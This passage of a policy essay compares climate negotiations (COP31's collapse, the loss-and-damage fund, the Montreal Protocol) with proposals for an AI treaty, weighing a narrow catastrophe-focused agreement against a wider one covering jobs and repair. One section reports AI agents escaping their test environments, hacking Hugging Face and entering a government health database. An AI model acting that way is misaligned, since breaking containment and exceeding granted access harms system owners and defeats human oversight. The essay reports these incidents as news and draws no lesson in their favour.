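But trust did not recover after the subject was admitted to the agenda. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that many diplomats at the June 2026 session lamented weakened trust in the UN process, and that finance was one of the greatest sources of tension between developed and developing countries. By then adaptation had three funds and loss and damage had one. The disputes were largely about money that donors had promised late, vaguely or not at all. The promise of $100 billion a year also created a deadline, which donors missed. Including a subject and then underfunding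 it seems to reduce trust too, and the record doesn't show whether this does more damage than excluding it.

The evidence on agreement is weaker still. Governments adopted the 1992 convention after dropping the insurance pool, and nearly every state joined. They also adopted the Kyoto Protocol without any provision for loss and damage. The early regime lost its largest emitter over Kyoto's lack of targets for developing countries, not over loss and damage. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any agreement that bound the United States without requiring commitments from developing countries. The Clinton administration signed the protocol anyway but never submitted it for ratification. Perlo blames negotiators who were too optimistic about what American politicians would accept while China could burn coal freely.

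Advocates of a wider AI agenda could reply that excusing a country from a duty is different from helping it cope with harm. That's true, but Kyoto still shows that terms designed to keep weaker countries in an agreement can drive a powerful country away.

### The collapse of the Antalya pact

COP31 appears to support the second premise, although the two sides give different accounts of the collapse of the talks. *COP31 climate talks collapse as EU and others reject deal* (Hobson, Jackson and Erkoyun, 2026, for Reuters) reports that Chris Bowen, the Australian minister who presided over the negotiations, named disagreements over both fossil fuels and climate finance as obstacles.

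In the European account, the pact failed because it left out fossil fuels, the main cause of climate change. European Parliament Research's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) says that a group of oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, blocked any mention of "transitioning away from fossil fuels", a phrase governments had agreed in Dubai in 2023. The group also rejected the word "clean" in a target to get 35 per cent of energy from electricity by 2035. The draft instead gave a large role to capturing carbon dioxide, which some delegates saw as a way to keep burning fossil fuels. Mohammad Ayoub of Saudi Arabia, speaking for the Arab Group, defended carbon capture, saying that climate change "requires all solutions on the table". Darragh O'Brien of Ireland, which held the EU's rotating presidency, said the EU would not endorse a decision "that does not even mention fossil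 fuels". A last-minute proposal with a veiled reference to them did not save the deal.

Chatterjee and Kung, relying partly on unnamed sources, give the other side's account. No draft had come out since Thursday 19 November, and several developing-country groups said nobody had consulted them since then. On Saturday evening the EU, with some island states and least developed countries, told the presidency they would reject any outcome without a roadmap for leaving fossil fuels. Other developing countries then asked the presidency to leave out anything that lacked consensus, including the roadmap, a voluntary Brazilian initiative. One delegate accused the Europeans of hypocrisy for buying African gas.

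Many of these countries also thought the pact was weak on climate finance, the tripling of adaptation money, and trade measures such as the EU's charge on carbon-intensive imports. India wanted finance to be largely public and on easy terms, and left with its demands unresolved, according to Hindustan Times' *No COP31 cover decision leaves India’s equity, finance demands unresolved* (2026). But in the closing session many developing countries said they were willing to adopt the text.

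The accounts also disagree about numbers. European Parliament Research counts more than 130 parties that refused the draft. Chatterjee and Kung say the groups that opposed the roadmap contain more than 100 developing countries. There are fewer than 200 parties, so at least thirty or so must be in both counts. This is partly because the counts measure different things, since a country could want fossil fuels mentioned without wanting a roadmap. Both sides also had a reason to count generously, and a country's membership of a group does not show what its government thought.

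Whichever account is right, finance was not the stated reason for rejecting the pact. The countries that complained most about money were mostly ready to accept the pact, while the EU and its allies, including some very vulnerable states, rejected it over mitigation. The collapse is therefore better evidence that neglecting mitigation can prevent agreement. A firm promise of $120 billion for adaptation might have persuaded some African governments to accept the fossil-fuel wording, but nobody offered one.

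A single failure is enough to show that a wide agenda doesn't guarantee agreement, and that adaptation can suffer in a dispute over something else. European Parliament Research lists adaptation for vulnerable countries and early warning systems among the points that were lost when the pact failed. But one failure doesn't establish that the wide agenda was the cause, because the agenda had been wide since 2009 and this was the first COP since then to end without an overall decision.

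### Whether money was traded for cuts

Negotiating two issues together can produce a deal that neither would produce alone. Suppose three governments must all agree, and each assigns a value to emissions cuts and to a fund.

| Government | Emissions cuts | Fund | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich importer of oil | +5 | −2 | +3 |
| Poor country that relies on coal | −2 | +4 | +2 |
| Oil exporter | −3 | 0 | −3 |

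If only the first two governments were negotiating, the poor country would veto the cuts alone, the rich one would veto the fund alone, and both would accept the package. The oil exporter would block the package because the fund gives it nothing. In principle, the other two could pay the exporter 3 or slightly more and still come out ahead. Saudi Arabia has sought help of this kind since the 1990s, but other governments have been reluctant to pay an oil exporter for selling less oil.

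The third premise would be false if developing countries had secured money by excusing other countries from emissions cuts. The main results of the last six COPs allow a rough check.

| COP | Adaptation and repair | Fossil fuels |
|---|---|---|
| Glasgow, 2021 | Goal of doubling adaptation finance; no loss-and-damage facility | "Phasedown" of coal power without carbon capture |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Loss-and-damage fund agreed | No phase-down of all fossil fuels |
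| Dubai, 2023 | Rules of the fund adopted | "Transitioning away from fossil fuels" |
| Baku, 2024 | General climate finance goal of $300 billion a year by 2035 | No new commitment |
| Belém, 2025 | Goal of tripling adaptation finance | No roadmap |
| Antalya, 2026 | No baseline for the tripling | No roadmap |

The climate talks show no steady pattern of one side gaining at the other's expense. Sharm el-Sheikh and Belém do look like trades. S&P Global's *COP30 delivers deal on adaptation finance but consensus on fossil fuels fails* (2025) reports that governments in Belém agreed to triple adaptation money but remained deeply divided over fossil fuels. According to the United Nations, more than 80 countries had backed the fossil fuel roadmap, which stayed in the draft until the final hours. In Dubai, however, developing countries got the loss and damage fund's rules on the first day and a sentence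 on fossil fuels at the end, and in Antalya they made little progress on either.

Oil exporters also opposed fossil-fuel wording whether or not money was on offer, so it is hard to argue that the fund caused their resistance. A more plausible complaint is that the EU wasted its leverage in 2022, when it agreed to the fund without getting the emissions commitments it had asked for. It could not offer the fund again in Antalya.

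All of this concerns wording, which is a poor guide to emissions. In 2023 governments promised to move away from fossil fuels, but carbon dioxide emissions from those fuels reached a record in 2024. Nobody can observe what emissions would have been under a treaty that didn't cover adaptation or loss and damage.

The subjects compete more directly for money. If a donor with a fixed climate budget pays for a seawall in Fiji, it has less left for solar panels in India. So far the effect has probably been small, because adaptation gets at most a quarter of climate finance and donors have pledged less than a billion dollars to the loss-and-damage fund. The third premise may therefore be true mainly because rich countries added these subjects to the agenda without spending much on them. A fund large enough to meet the need might harm mitigation more.

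### Experiments on crowding out

Gore feared that talk of adaptation would make people care less about cutting emissions. Critics of the focus on AI catastrophe similarly fear that it will make people care less about present harms. *Big bang, low bar*, an article on how the public discusses extreme risks, quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* urging people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

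Hoes and Gilardi tested the critics' fear in three online experiments with 9,300 Americans and 1,500 Britons between February and June 2024. Some participants read five news headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were, or how much they would matter.

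The headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third. The increase in the third experiment was not statistically significant after correction for the large number of tests.

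One result did suggest distraction. In the May experiment, people who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The larger June experiment found a difference of 0.11 points in the other direction, which could easily be due to chance. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction.

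Their finding weakens one argument for a wider AI agenda, since talk of catastrophe does not seem to make the public forget about bias or fraud. The AI version of the third premise concerns the reverse effect, whether attention to bias and fraud makes people care less about catastrophe. Finding no crowding out in one direction is only a weak reason to expect none in the other.

The climate experiments bear more directly on the premise. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people one of three versions of a news article about an irrigation technology, which described it as improving efficiency, cutting emissions or protecting farms against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change as a higher priority than those who read the others, and were more willing to subsidise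 the technology. A second experiment, about air conditioning in public buildings, did not reproduce this result. Neither experiment gave any sign that discussing adaptation reduced support for mitigation.

Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025), in *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, ran a similar test with 513 Norwegian vegetable and potato farmers, 369 of whom answered all the questions on the main outcome. One group watched an animated video that presented cover crops, which protect the soil between harvests, as a way to adapt to climate change. Another watched a version about cutting emissions, and a control group watched no video. Farmers who saw the adaptation video supported Norway's plan to cut agricultural emissions more than the control group did, while the mitigation video had no significant effect. But neither video changed how many farmers later applied for a cover-crop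 subsidy, the study's measure of behaviour.

Byfuglien and colleagues cite Carrico's study as showing that an adaptation message increased support for mitigation, but they don't mention that the effect was limited to moderates and did not replicate. They also cite five experiments in four countries by Urban and colleagues (2021), two of which found that thinking about adaptation first improved attitudes to mitigation. The combined evidence is fairly good that adaptation messages don't reduce public support for emissions cuts, but it is much less clear whether they increase it.

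### Public attention and negotiators' time

These experiments measure individuals' opinions, mostly within minutes of reading or watching something. A person can worry about fraud and bioweapons at once, but diplomats have limited time, and meetings about one leave less of it for the other.

Suppose a small island sends four negotiators to a ten-day conference, and each can attend three meetings a day. Together they can attend 120 meetings. If the agenda has ten subjects with twelve meetings each, they can cover everything. If it grows to fifteen subjects, they must miss a third of the meetings, while the EU can send more people. A wider agenda may therefore be hardest on the delegations it is supposed to help.

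Negotiators were short of time at the end of COP31. Chatterjee and Kung describe new drafts appearing on the last night on the pact, finance, mitigation, adaptation and other subjects, while many delegates were leaving and the organisers worried that too few would remain to take decisions. With fewer subjects, negotiators might have found a compromise on fossil fuels. But keeping a subject off the agenda also takes time, as the 48-hour dispute before COP27 showed. Nobody seems to have measured whether time spent on adaptation and repair reduced the time spent on mitigation.

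Officials may also misjudge the public. *Anticipating moral hazard undermines climate mitigation* (2022) reports an experimental game in which one player, as policymaker, decided whether to use geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming). The others, as citizens, chose how much to contribute to mitigation. Citizens kept contributing even when the policymaker used geoengineering. But policymakers expected them to stop, so they did not use it, which left everyone worse off. If treaty negotiators think the same way, they might keep adaptation out of an AI agreement because they wrongly expect it to weaken support for prevention.

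### A narrow treaty first

Supporters of a narrow treaty can accept that the public can care about several things at once, but their main concern is what governments can agree on in time. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, report that some researchers prioritize preventing an existential catastrophe, alongside work on current harms, because such a catastrophe is irreversible. If arguments over compensation delayed a treaty by ten years, it would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe that happened in the fifth.

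A narrow treaty could also start with few members, because the United States, China and a handful of other states could put controls on nearly all frontier developers. Each extra subject gives more governments a reason to insist on joining the talks, and if decisions require consensus, each of them gets a veto. Extra subjects also give opponents at home something to attack. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the US Senate, and senators who might support limits on bioweapons could easily refuse to pay for lost jobs in Manila. Once the controls were working, governments could negotiate about other harms with less urgency.

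The AI summits offer some support for this position. Perlo contrasts the early meetings, where a few dozen countries discussed a narrow set of safety concerns, with the Paris summit of February 2025, which had global representation and also covered energy, water and less widely spoken languages. He thinks binding agreements are needed and that Paris moved away from them. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the Paris declaration. The New Delhi declaration a year later was even broader and did not mention risk.

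The wider agenda may not have been to blame. A US government more hostile to regulation had taken office three weeks before the Paris summit, and the narrower meetings at Bletchley and Seoul had not produced anything binding either. Perlo himself blames a lack of urgency and wants future summits to discuss adaptation as well as control.

A more serious difficulty is that a treaty that addresses one harm first can leave the others unaddressed for a long time. The 1992 convention largely put mitigation first, and small islands waited thirty years for a loss and damage fund. A promise to deal with other harms later would be more credible if the treaty set a date, or if weaker states could still withhold something the stronger ones needed. Their participation might be such a thing, because a developer that disliked the rules could move its computers to a country outside the treaty.

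### Separate agreements for separate harms

Another option is to address the remaining harms in separate agreements, negotiated at the same time by people who understand them. Labour ministries could deal with the pay of data workers through the International Labour Organization, and health ministries could set standards for medical translation through the World Health Organization. The UN convention against cybercrime, adopted in 2024, already covers online fraud and child sexual abuse material. These subjects have little in common beyond the technology, and officials who can inspect a data centre may know nothing about bereaved families or call centres.

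Separation also limits the damage when talks fail. The separate decisions at COP31, including those on adaptation, survived the collapse of the pact because each had its own text. Carbon Brief describes some of the results as fairly limited or procedural, but they were better than nothing. If negotiators had put everything in one document, the dispute over fossil fuels would have blocked every decision.

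The drawback of separate agreements is that weaker countries lose the chance to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another. In the example with three governments, the rich country accepts the fund only because it comes with emissions cuts. A separate AI agreement on repair would have the same problem, since the countries that would pay could decline to join. Small states would also have to send people to more meetings.

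Separate agreements probably work best for harms that powerful countries suffer too. Rich governments have their own reasons to cooperate against fraud and child abuse material. They have far less reason to attend talks about mistranslated Tigrinya or lost outsourcing contracts, so these harms are the most likely to need to be part of a larger bargain.

### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the most successful environmental treaty, is good evidence for both alternatives. It began by controlling eight chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light. Most were CFCs, used in refrigerators and spray cans. The treaty contains nothing on adaptation, such as sun protection, and provides no compensation for skin cancer. Every UN member state eventually joined, and governments have phased out around 99 per cent of the controlled substances.

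The Montreal Protocol also supports the case for separate agreements. It was written to protect the ozone layer, but the CFCs it controls are also powerful greenhouse gases. Guus Velders and colleagues estimated in 2007 that by 2010 it would have cut warming emissions by five to six times as much as Kyoto's first round of targets. This was possible partly because the protocol did not have to wait for an agreement on coal and oil.

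But the protocol's narrow scope was not enough to bring everyone in. In 1987 developing countries got an extra ten years to comply, but China and India stayed out because replacing CFCs would be costly and Western companies owned many of the substitutes. In London in 1990, governments agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra costs of complying. Its first three-year budget was $160 million, with another $80 million if the two countries joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

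Developed countries contribute according to the UN's scale for sharing its own budget, which is based mainly on national income. They agreed on $965 million for 2024 to 2026, more than the loss-and-damage fund has received in pledges since it began. Developed and developing countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee of the protocol's fund, and a proposal put to a vote needs a majority of each group to pass. The protocol also pressed countries to join by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with countries that stayed outside.

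China and India's refusal is some evidence that a treaty loses members if it doesn't address their needs. But they needed help paying for prevention, not for harm, so in climate terms the Multilateral Fund provides mitigation finance. It was also a good investment for the donors, because every tonne of CFCs that India did not release protected people in Sweden and Australia. Donors get no such return from paying for loss and damage.

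The ozone case cannot show that it is safe for agreements in general to leave out harm. Skin cancer from a thinner ozone layer mainly threatened light-skinned people far from the equator, many of them in rich countries, so the harms the protocol left out were not the ones that mattered most to its weaker members. No group like AOSIS had a reason to demand repair. Substitutes for CFCs also became available quickly, so the harm stopped growing before anyone had to decide who should pay for it.

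The protocol does suggest improving the narrow AI treaty by adding a fund for the costs of compliance. If the treaty required every country to screen orders for synthetic DNA, secure its large data centres and report dangerous incidents, the fund could pay for laboratories and inspectors in Kenya or Bangladesh. If the treaty also restricted the release of powerful open models, the fund could help countries that relied on them to buy safer alternatives. Rich countries would have a selfish reason to contribute, as they did with CFCs, because an unguarded laboratory anywhere could endanger them. The fund would not help a former call-centre worker in Manila, who would have to depend on the Philippine government or another agreement.

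## Where the comparison between climate and AI breaks down

The fourth premise, that an AI regime would resemble the climate regime in the relevant respects, has reasonable support. Schiff (2026), in *Future Trends in Global AI Governance*, compares AI governance with the regimes for aviation, climate change, organic food and open-source software, and finds it closest to the climate regime. In both, governments agree on broad goals, leave the details to each country, enforce very little and put poor countries at a disadvantage.

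Two regimes can be weak in the same way for different reasons. The argument for a wider AI agenda therefore holds only if AI harms resemble climate harms and the countries that suffer them can make similar demands.

### Shared and separate causes

Mitigation, adaptation, and loss and damage all address a problem caused by greenhouse gases. If emissions cuts prevent 30 centimetres of sea-level rise around an island, the islanders can build a lower sea wall and will lose fewer fields and graves. Mitigation lowers the cost of adaptation and repair, so a country that expects to pay for repair has an extra reason to cut its emissions.

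Suppose an AI company trains its model to refuse questions about making viruses more contagious, and the refusals work perfectly. The risk of an AI-assisted bioweapon falls. But the safeguard changes nothing for an American insurer that used the same model to replace a call centre in Manila, because its customers don't ask about viruses. A welfare office that screens applications with the model still wrongly rejects the same people. The safeguard might even speed up job losses, since businesses hand over work more readily to a model they trust.

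AI harms have separate causes, which weakens the case for putting them all into one treaty. In 1991 a delegate who cared about lost land had to care about emissions, but a delegate who cares about data workers' pay can ignore bioweapons. Governments also lose an excuse for addressing one harm and neglecting the others. Rich countries could say, with some truth, that cutting emissions was the best way to limit loss and damage, but a government that signs a treaty on bioweapons can't claim to have done anything for call-centre workers.

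Some AI harms do share a cause, such as competition between developers. In AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026), António Guterres warns of "a race to the bottom on AI safety". An essay in *Resources*, a magazine on energy and environmental policy, argues that without federal rules no American company has an incentive to slow down. A company in a hurry may cut short its tests of whether a model helps with bioweapons and skip its tests in Tigrinya altogether. A rule that gave every company more time could reduce both harms, but one that required only the bioweapons tests might lead companies to neglect Tigrinya even more.

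Poor control of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, is another shared cause. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how a swarm of OpenAI agents broke out of their test environments in July 2026 and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. People who fear losing control of AI worry about the same failure in more capable agents, so better control would help prevent both break-ins like these and a possible catastrophe.

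General ability also contributes to several harms. An agent that can do a day's office work unsupervised can replace an office worker, and many of the same skills would help it attack a computer network. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for companies to "pace the frontier" by coordinating a slowdown. According to Deccan Chronicle's *UN Calls for 'Urgent Action' To Rein In AI* (2026), his competitors Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly supported him.

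A slowdown is the closest AI equivalent to cutting emissions, because it would address both catastrophe and job losses. Businesses would still adopt existing models, much as past emissions continue to warm the planet. A slowdown could also delay models that work well in Tigrinya.

Whether catastrophic risks and job losses belong in one negotiation depends partly on how governments try to prevent catastrophe. Most of the controls promised in autumn 2026 are tests and safeguards for particular dangers and have little to do with employment. If governments agreed to limit the pace of development instead, the Philippines would have a direct interest in the limit, and it would be hard to keep job losses out of the talks.

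### Who warns of catastrophe

The small island states sought compensation while also fearing extinction, because they expected to lose some land whatever happened and all of it if emissions kept rising. Nobody could plausibly accuse them of letting compensation distract from the greater danger, since they faced it themselves.

The most prominent warnings about AI come from the people building it. AsiaOne's *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reports that Amodei told the Security Council on 23 September that AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole, and that Altman said, "We could lose control of the future to AI." The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report, spoke of a danger that "none can contain alone".

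Governments, mostly of rich countries, have joined them. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), which Finland and Norway launched two days before the Council met, was signed by 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission. It calls for mandatory testing before companies deploy frontier models and asks UN members to explore creating an institution that could verify compliance. Neither the United States nor China signed. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global governance. The leading laboratories have warned of catastrophe at the UN, but the United States, which hosts most of them, has opposed an international response.

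Many developing countries are more afraid of missing out on AI than of its risks. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes Nigeria's vice president, Kashim Shettima: "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia." Bangladesh's prime minister warned of an AI divide. A year earlier, Somalia's president spoke of "digital colonialism", according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

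Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, find that developing countries' most pressing concerns tend to be needs such as public health, education and early warnings for farmers, rather than catastrophic risks from frontier models. They work at Fudan University in Shanghai, and their conclusion suits the Chinese government, which promotes AI abroad as a means of development. But the speeches at the UN mostly support their finding.

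There are important exceptions. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa signed the Nordic call, as did the prime minister of Singapore, which belongs to AOSIS. Liberia, one of the least developed countries, warned the Council that hesitation now could become "tomorrow's catastrophe". Pakistan, which led the G77 when the group won the loss-and-damage fund, took a middle position. Its foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, said that he took the calls for a slowdown seriously but that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping". Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026) reports that he also backed a Chinese-led initiative on AI cooperation.

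None of these speakers is reported to have both warned of catastrophe and demanded repair, as AOSIS did. An engineered virus could start anywhere and reach everyone, so no group of countries can show that it would be harmed first. This makes an AI version of AOSIS less likely, though it doesn't make anyone's claim to repair less just.

The division could also help negotiators, because parties that want different things, such as Norway with testing everywhere and Bangladesh with technology, have something to trade. The main obstacle is suspicion, since companies that ask for strict controls may profit if the controls keep out competitors. Their warnings are still useful to future claimants, because a company whose chief executive has described the danger to the Security Council will find it harder to argue in court that nobody could have foreseen it.

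### What other countries can offer or withhold

Developing countries could hold up climate negotiations, and their future emissions made their participation important. A treaty that bound only Europe and North America could not have stopped warming once China and India had industrialised. Perlo sees no direct parallel in AI, because a few countries control the most advanced computing, and India and Brazil are unlikely ever to matter as much to AI as they do to emissions.

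Cai and Guan's figures support him. Private investment in AI totalled $344.7 billion worldwide in 2025. The United States attracted $285.9 billion of this, or 83 per cent, China $12.4 billion and the United Kingdom $5.9 billion. All other countries together attracted about 12 per cent. The figures exclude state spending, which matters especially in China.

Votes are the most obvious leverage the other countries have. The Center on International Cooperation reports that 128 of 194 statements to the General Assembly in September 2026 mentioned AI, up from only five delegations four years earlier. But the Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding. Cai and Guan observe that developing countries have the most say where rules are least binding, and the least influence over technical standards and export controls. The Security Council can bind states, but the United States and China can each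 veto its resolutions.

Developing countries had leverage in the climate talks because rich governments wanted them to join a global agreement on emissions. The present US government doesn't want a global AI agreement, so a bloc of countries gains no leverage over it by refusing to join one.

Access to markets could give countries more leverage. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, urges every country to exclude companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). Suppose a developer makes $20 million a year in Ghana. If obeying a Ghanaian safety rule would cost it $100 million a year, it will leave. But if ten countries with equally valuable markets adopt the same rule and accept the same tests, leaving would cost the developer $200 million a year, and it will probably comply.

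India might be large enough to try this alone, but smaller countries would have to act together. Cai and Guan doubt that these countries will form a lasting bloc. Some depend on American cloud services and others on Chinese ones, and the UAE has little in common with Fiji. Cai and Guan expect looser coalitions on single subjects, such as the price of computing power or data in local languages.

At the UN, the Democratic Republic of Congo and South Africa both linked AI to their minerals. Congo mines roughly three-quarters of the world's cobalt, so it can affect the price. But most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and electronics, and Chinese companies refine most of it. Congo could use its cobalt to bargain for refineries and perhaps data centres, but it would have more trouble using it to make an American AI developer compensate the victims of a fraud in Kinshasa.

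Sites for data centres are becoming more valuable, partly because Americans object to having data centres nearby. Resources cites a report that local opposition has halted or delayed about $156 billion of potential investment in the United States. Countries with money and plentiful energy, such as the UAE and Saudi Arabia, are best placed to benefit. Africa has about 260 data centres, compared with more than 4,400 in the United States, and many of the poorest countries lack reliable electricity.

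The most serious leverage may be the power to host models outside an agreement. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026) suggests that the strongest argument for involving more states is that a regime must be global to be effective, since bad actors can move or hide their location. President Javier Milei has already promised that Argentina will not regulate AI preemptively and will offer limited liability and tax incentives to companies operating with AI agents.

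Training a frontier model takes huge numbers of advanced chips, which the United States can refuse to export. Running a copy of a published model takes far fewer. As the cost of any given ability falls, more countries will be able to host dangerous models, so the leverage they get from threatening to do so should grow, as India's did when its emissions rose. But a government that made this threat would endanger its own people, and other states might respond with sanctions.

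Together, these assets are weaker and more scattered than those the G77 had in the climate talks. They also support some demands better than others. Producers already have a selfish reason to fund safety abroad, but the Philippines has little it could withhold to make them pay for lost jobs. This difference in leverage weakens the prediction that developing countries will win repair, and makes help with access and safety a more realistic demand.

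### Harm from a product people want

*Notes from the other existential risk* points out that nobody claimed fossil fuels would cure cancer, whereas people actively pursue the benefits of AI. This slightly overstates the contrast, because developing countries also wanted cheap energy and resisted limits on it. But a village can replace a diesel generator with solar panels and still have electricity. Safer models could similarly reduce the risk of fraud or bioweapons while keeping the benefits of AI. They could not prevent job losses in this way, because a model that answers customers cheaply and well displaces workers by doing exactly what makes it useful.

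A country harmed by AI may also want to use it, whereas island states had no use for other countries' emissions. The Philippines may want the model to which it lost call-centre contracts, and a surviving firm in Manila may rent it to keep its remaining clients. A producer can therefore offer access instead of the money an island state would have asked for. Kratsios made an offer of this kind at the Security Council, when he said that the United States wanted its "allies and partners" to share in the technology's benefits.

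A narrow treaty could deprive poorer countries of AI models with openly published weights. Cai and Guan explain that governments and companies can adapt these models to local needs, often under generous terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, uses a licence with few commercial conditions, while Meta's Llama licence restricts only businesses with more than 700 million monthly users. Developers usually keep the training data private, which prevents a full audit, and users still need chips and engineers to run the models. But a treaty that restricted open models because terrorists might use them would also take them away from users such as hospitals in Bangladesh.

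This strengthens the case for giving developing countries something in return for their cooperation. Under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them and, in exchange, gained a right to peaceful nuclear technology. Hatz describes a similar proposal for AI, "Chips for Peace", which the legal researcher Cullen O'Keefe made in 2024. Participating states would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits widely and jointly restrict the supply of essential inputs, such as advanced chips, to states that stayed out.

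Hatz also reports the objection that a club of advanced states could deepen the divide between countries. The Soviet Union rejected the first American plan for international control of nuclear technology, in 1946, because it saw the plan as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI agreement would look fairer if its benefits were specific. Cai and Guan suggest a shared computing centre in each region, with at least 10,000 high-end chips, which the least developed countries could use cheaply. That would help a university in Dhaka, but it would not repair harm already done, such as the loss of a job to AI.

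### No equivalent of a tonne of carbon dioxide

A tonne of carbon dioxide has the same effect on the climate wherever it comes from. Negotiators can therefore add up emissions, set targets in tonnes and work out each country's share, as AOSIS did for half of its proposed contributions.

Computing power is the closest thing AI has to a measure like tonnes of emissions. Under EU law, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. But developers can use the same number of calculations to train a weather model or one that is good at hacking, and methods improve every year, so the same number of calculations produces a more capable model.

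Resources mentions a possible "token tax". Tokens are the fragments of words that models process and generate, so counting them measures how much people use AI. The US government could invest the revenue in a permanent public fund for Americans, an idea that Anthropic and OpenAI both support. However, the tax would be the same on a token used for fraud as on one used for medical advice. Models also tend to split text in less-used languages into more tokens, so a flat tax could charge a Tigrinya speaker more than an English speaker for the same question. The fund also would not help people in other countries, such as the Philippines.

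Measures of governance don't fill the gap. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026) gives countries in the global North an average score of 55 and those in the global South 27, but these scores measure how far governments have adopted and implemented rules. A country could score low because it has hardly any AI to regulate.

Schiff sees a trade-off in the scope of an agreement. A narrow agreement can set clearer objectives, which makes it easier to monitor and enforce. A broader one can cover inequality and damage to social cohesion, but officials struggle to measure these, and companies may game whatever metrics officials choose.

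The trade-off weakens the case for a wide agenda less than it might seem, because catastrophic risk is hard to measure too. Nobody has a unit for the risk of losing control of AI. The leaders who signed the Nordic call refer to "capability thresholds", which experts would have to define separately for each danger. Climate negotiators also added adaptation to their agenda without a common unit for it, and the loss-and-damage fund accepts money without calculating anyone's emissions. For AI, the lack of a measure mainly affects how contributions can be divided. They could be based on national income or company revenue, but not on each producer's share of the harm.

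### China as producer and claimant

China's status as a developing country in the climate talks has annoyed American politicians since Kyoto. Perlo notes that in 2023 the House of Representatives unanimously passed the "PRC Is Not a Developing Country Act".

The climate classification became awkward gradually as China's emissions grew, but a similar classification for AI would be awkward from the start because China is already one of the two main producers. The World Internet Conference proposes assigning AI obligations according to a country's level of development, technological capacity and foundations for governance, and cites common but differentiated responsibilities as a model. China would owe more than almost anyone if obligations depended on technological capacity, but much less than Norway, which builds no frontier models, if they depended on income per person. The United States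 would be unlikely to accept a formula that excused its main competitor.

Any rule that charged AI producers would charge Chinese ones, so the G77 and China are less likely to make a united claim for repair than they were in the climate talks. China's role as a producer does make a united claim for access more likely. At the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, attacked unnamed powers that sought "digital hegemony" and urged countries to promote open-source models. Chinese companies also sell cloud computing across Africa and Southeast Asia. A country that can choose between American and Chinese suppliers can ask both for better terms, though it may be reluctant to bring a claim against either.

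*Notes from the other existential risk* warns against assuming that China will always obstruct. Many climate campaigners once saw it as obstructive, but it now makes over 80 per cent of the world's solar panels. The Center on International Cooperation reports that China and the United States reached a narrow deal on AI incidents in September 2026. The deal is encouraging for preventing catastrophe, but it also shows other countries that these two can make agreements about frontier AI without them.

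### Thirty-one years

Governments agreed to create the loss-and-damage fund almost 31 years after AOSIS proposed its insurance pool. If a similar claim for AI were made now and took as long, it would succeed in 2057, when a call-centre worker who is 25 today would be 56.

AI institutions have moved quickly so far, but a fast start on meetings and general principles is very weak evidence of how soon anyone will pay. The General Assembly decided in August 2025 to hold a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and Global Issues' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) previewed its opening in Geneva less than a year later. The climate regime also began quickly, with governments adopting the UNFCCC fifteen months after they started negotiating it in February 1991.

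AI changes much faster than the climate. Resources contrasts the greatest climate risks, which lie decades or centuries away, with AI catastrophes that some experts expect within several years. According to Schiff, EU legislators had been working on AI rules for years when generative AI caught them unprepared in late 2022. They amended their law quickly, but he expects major changes to be harder now that it is in force.

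This speed adds to the worry that arguments over compensation would delay controls on the most dangerous models. But supporters of a wider treaty can answer that compensation is harder to postpone for AI than for climate. When countries agreed to create the loss and damage fund in 2022, most of the damage from rising seas was still to come, so even a late fund could be useful. If AI replaced Manila's call centre workers within five years, a fund agreed in year twenty would arrive after they had found other jobs or given up looking.

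Because AI develops quickly, a fixed list of harms in an agreement would soon be out of date, and the drafters would need to include a quick way to revise it. The Montreal Protocol offers a partial model. Its members can vote to tighten controls on chemicals already listed, and the result binds them all without each country having to ratify it. The United States and China would probably resist such a vote on AI.

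When people lose work, paying quickly may matter more than establishing the exact cause. A fund could copy parametric insurance and pay a country whenever employment in its outsourcing industry fell by, say, 10 per cent in a year. It would sometimes pay for an ordinary recession, and donors would object. But workers would get help while still out of work, and nobody would have to prove which model had replaced them.
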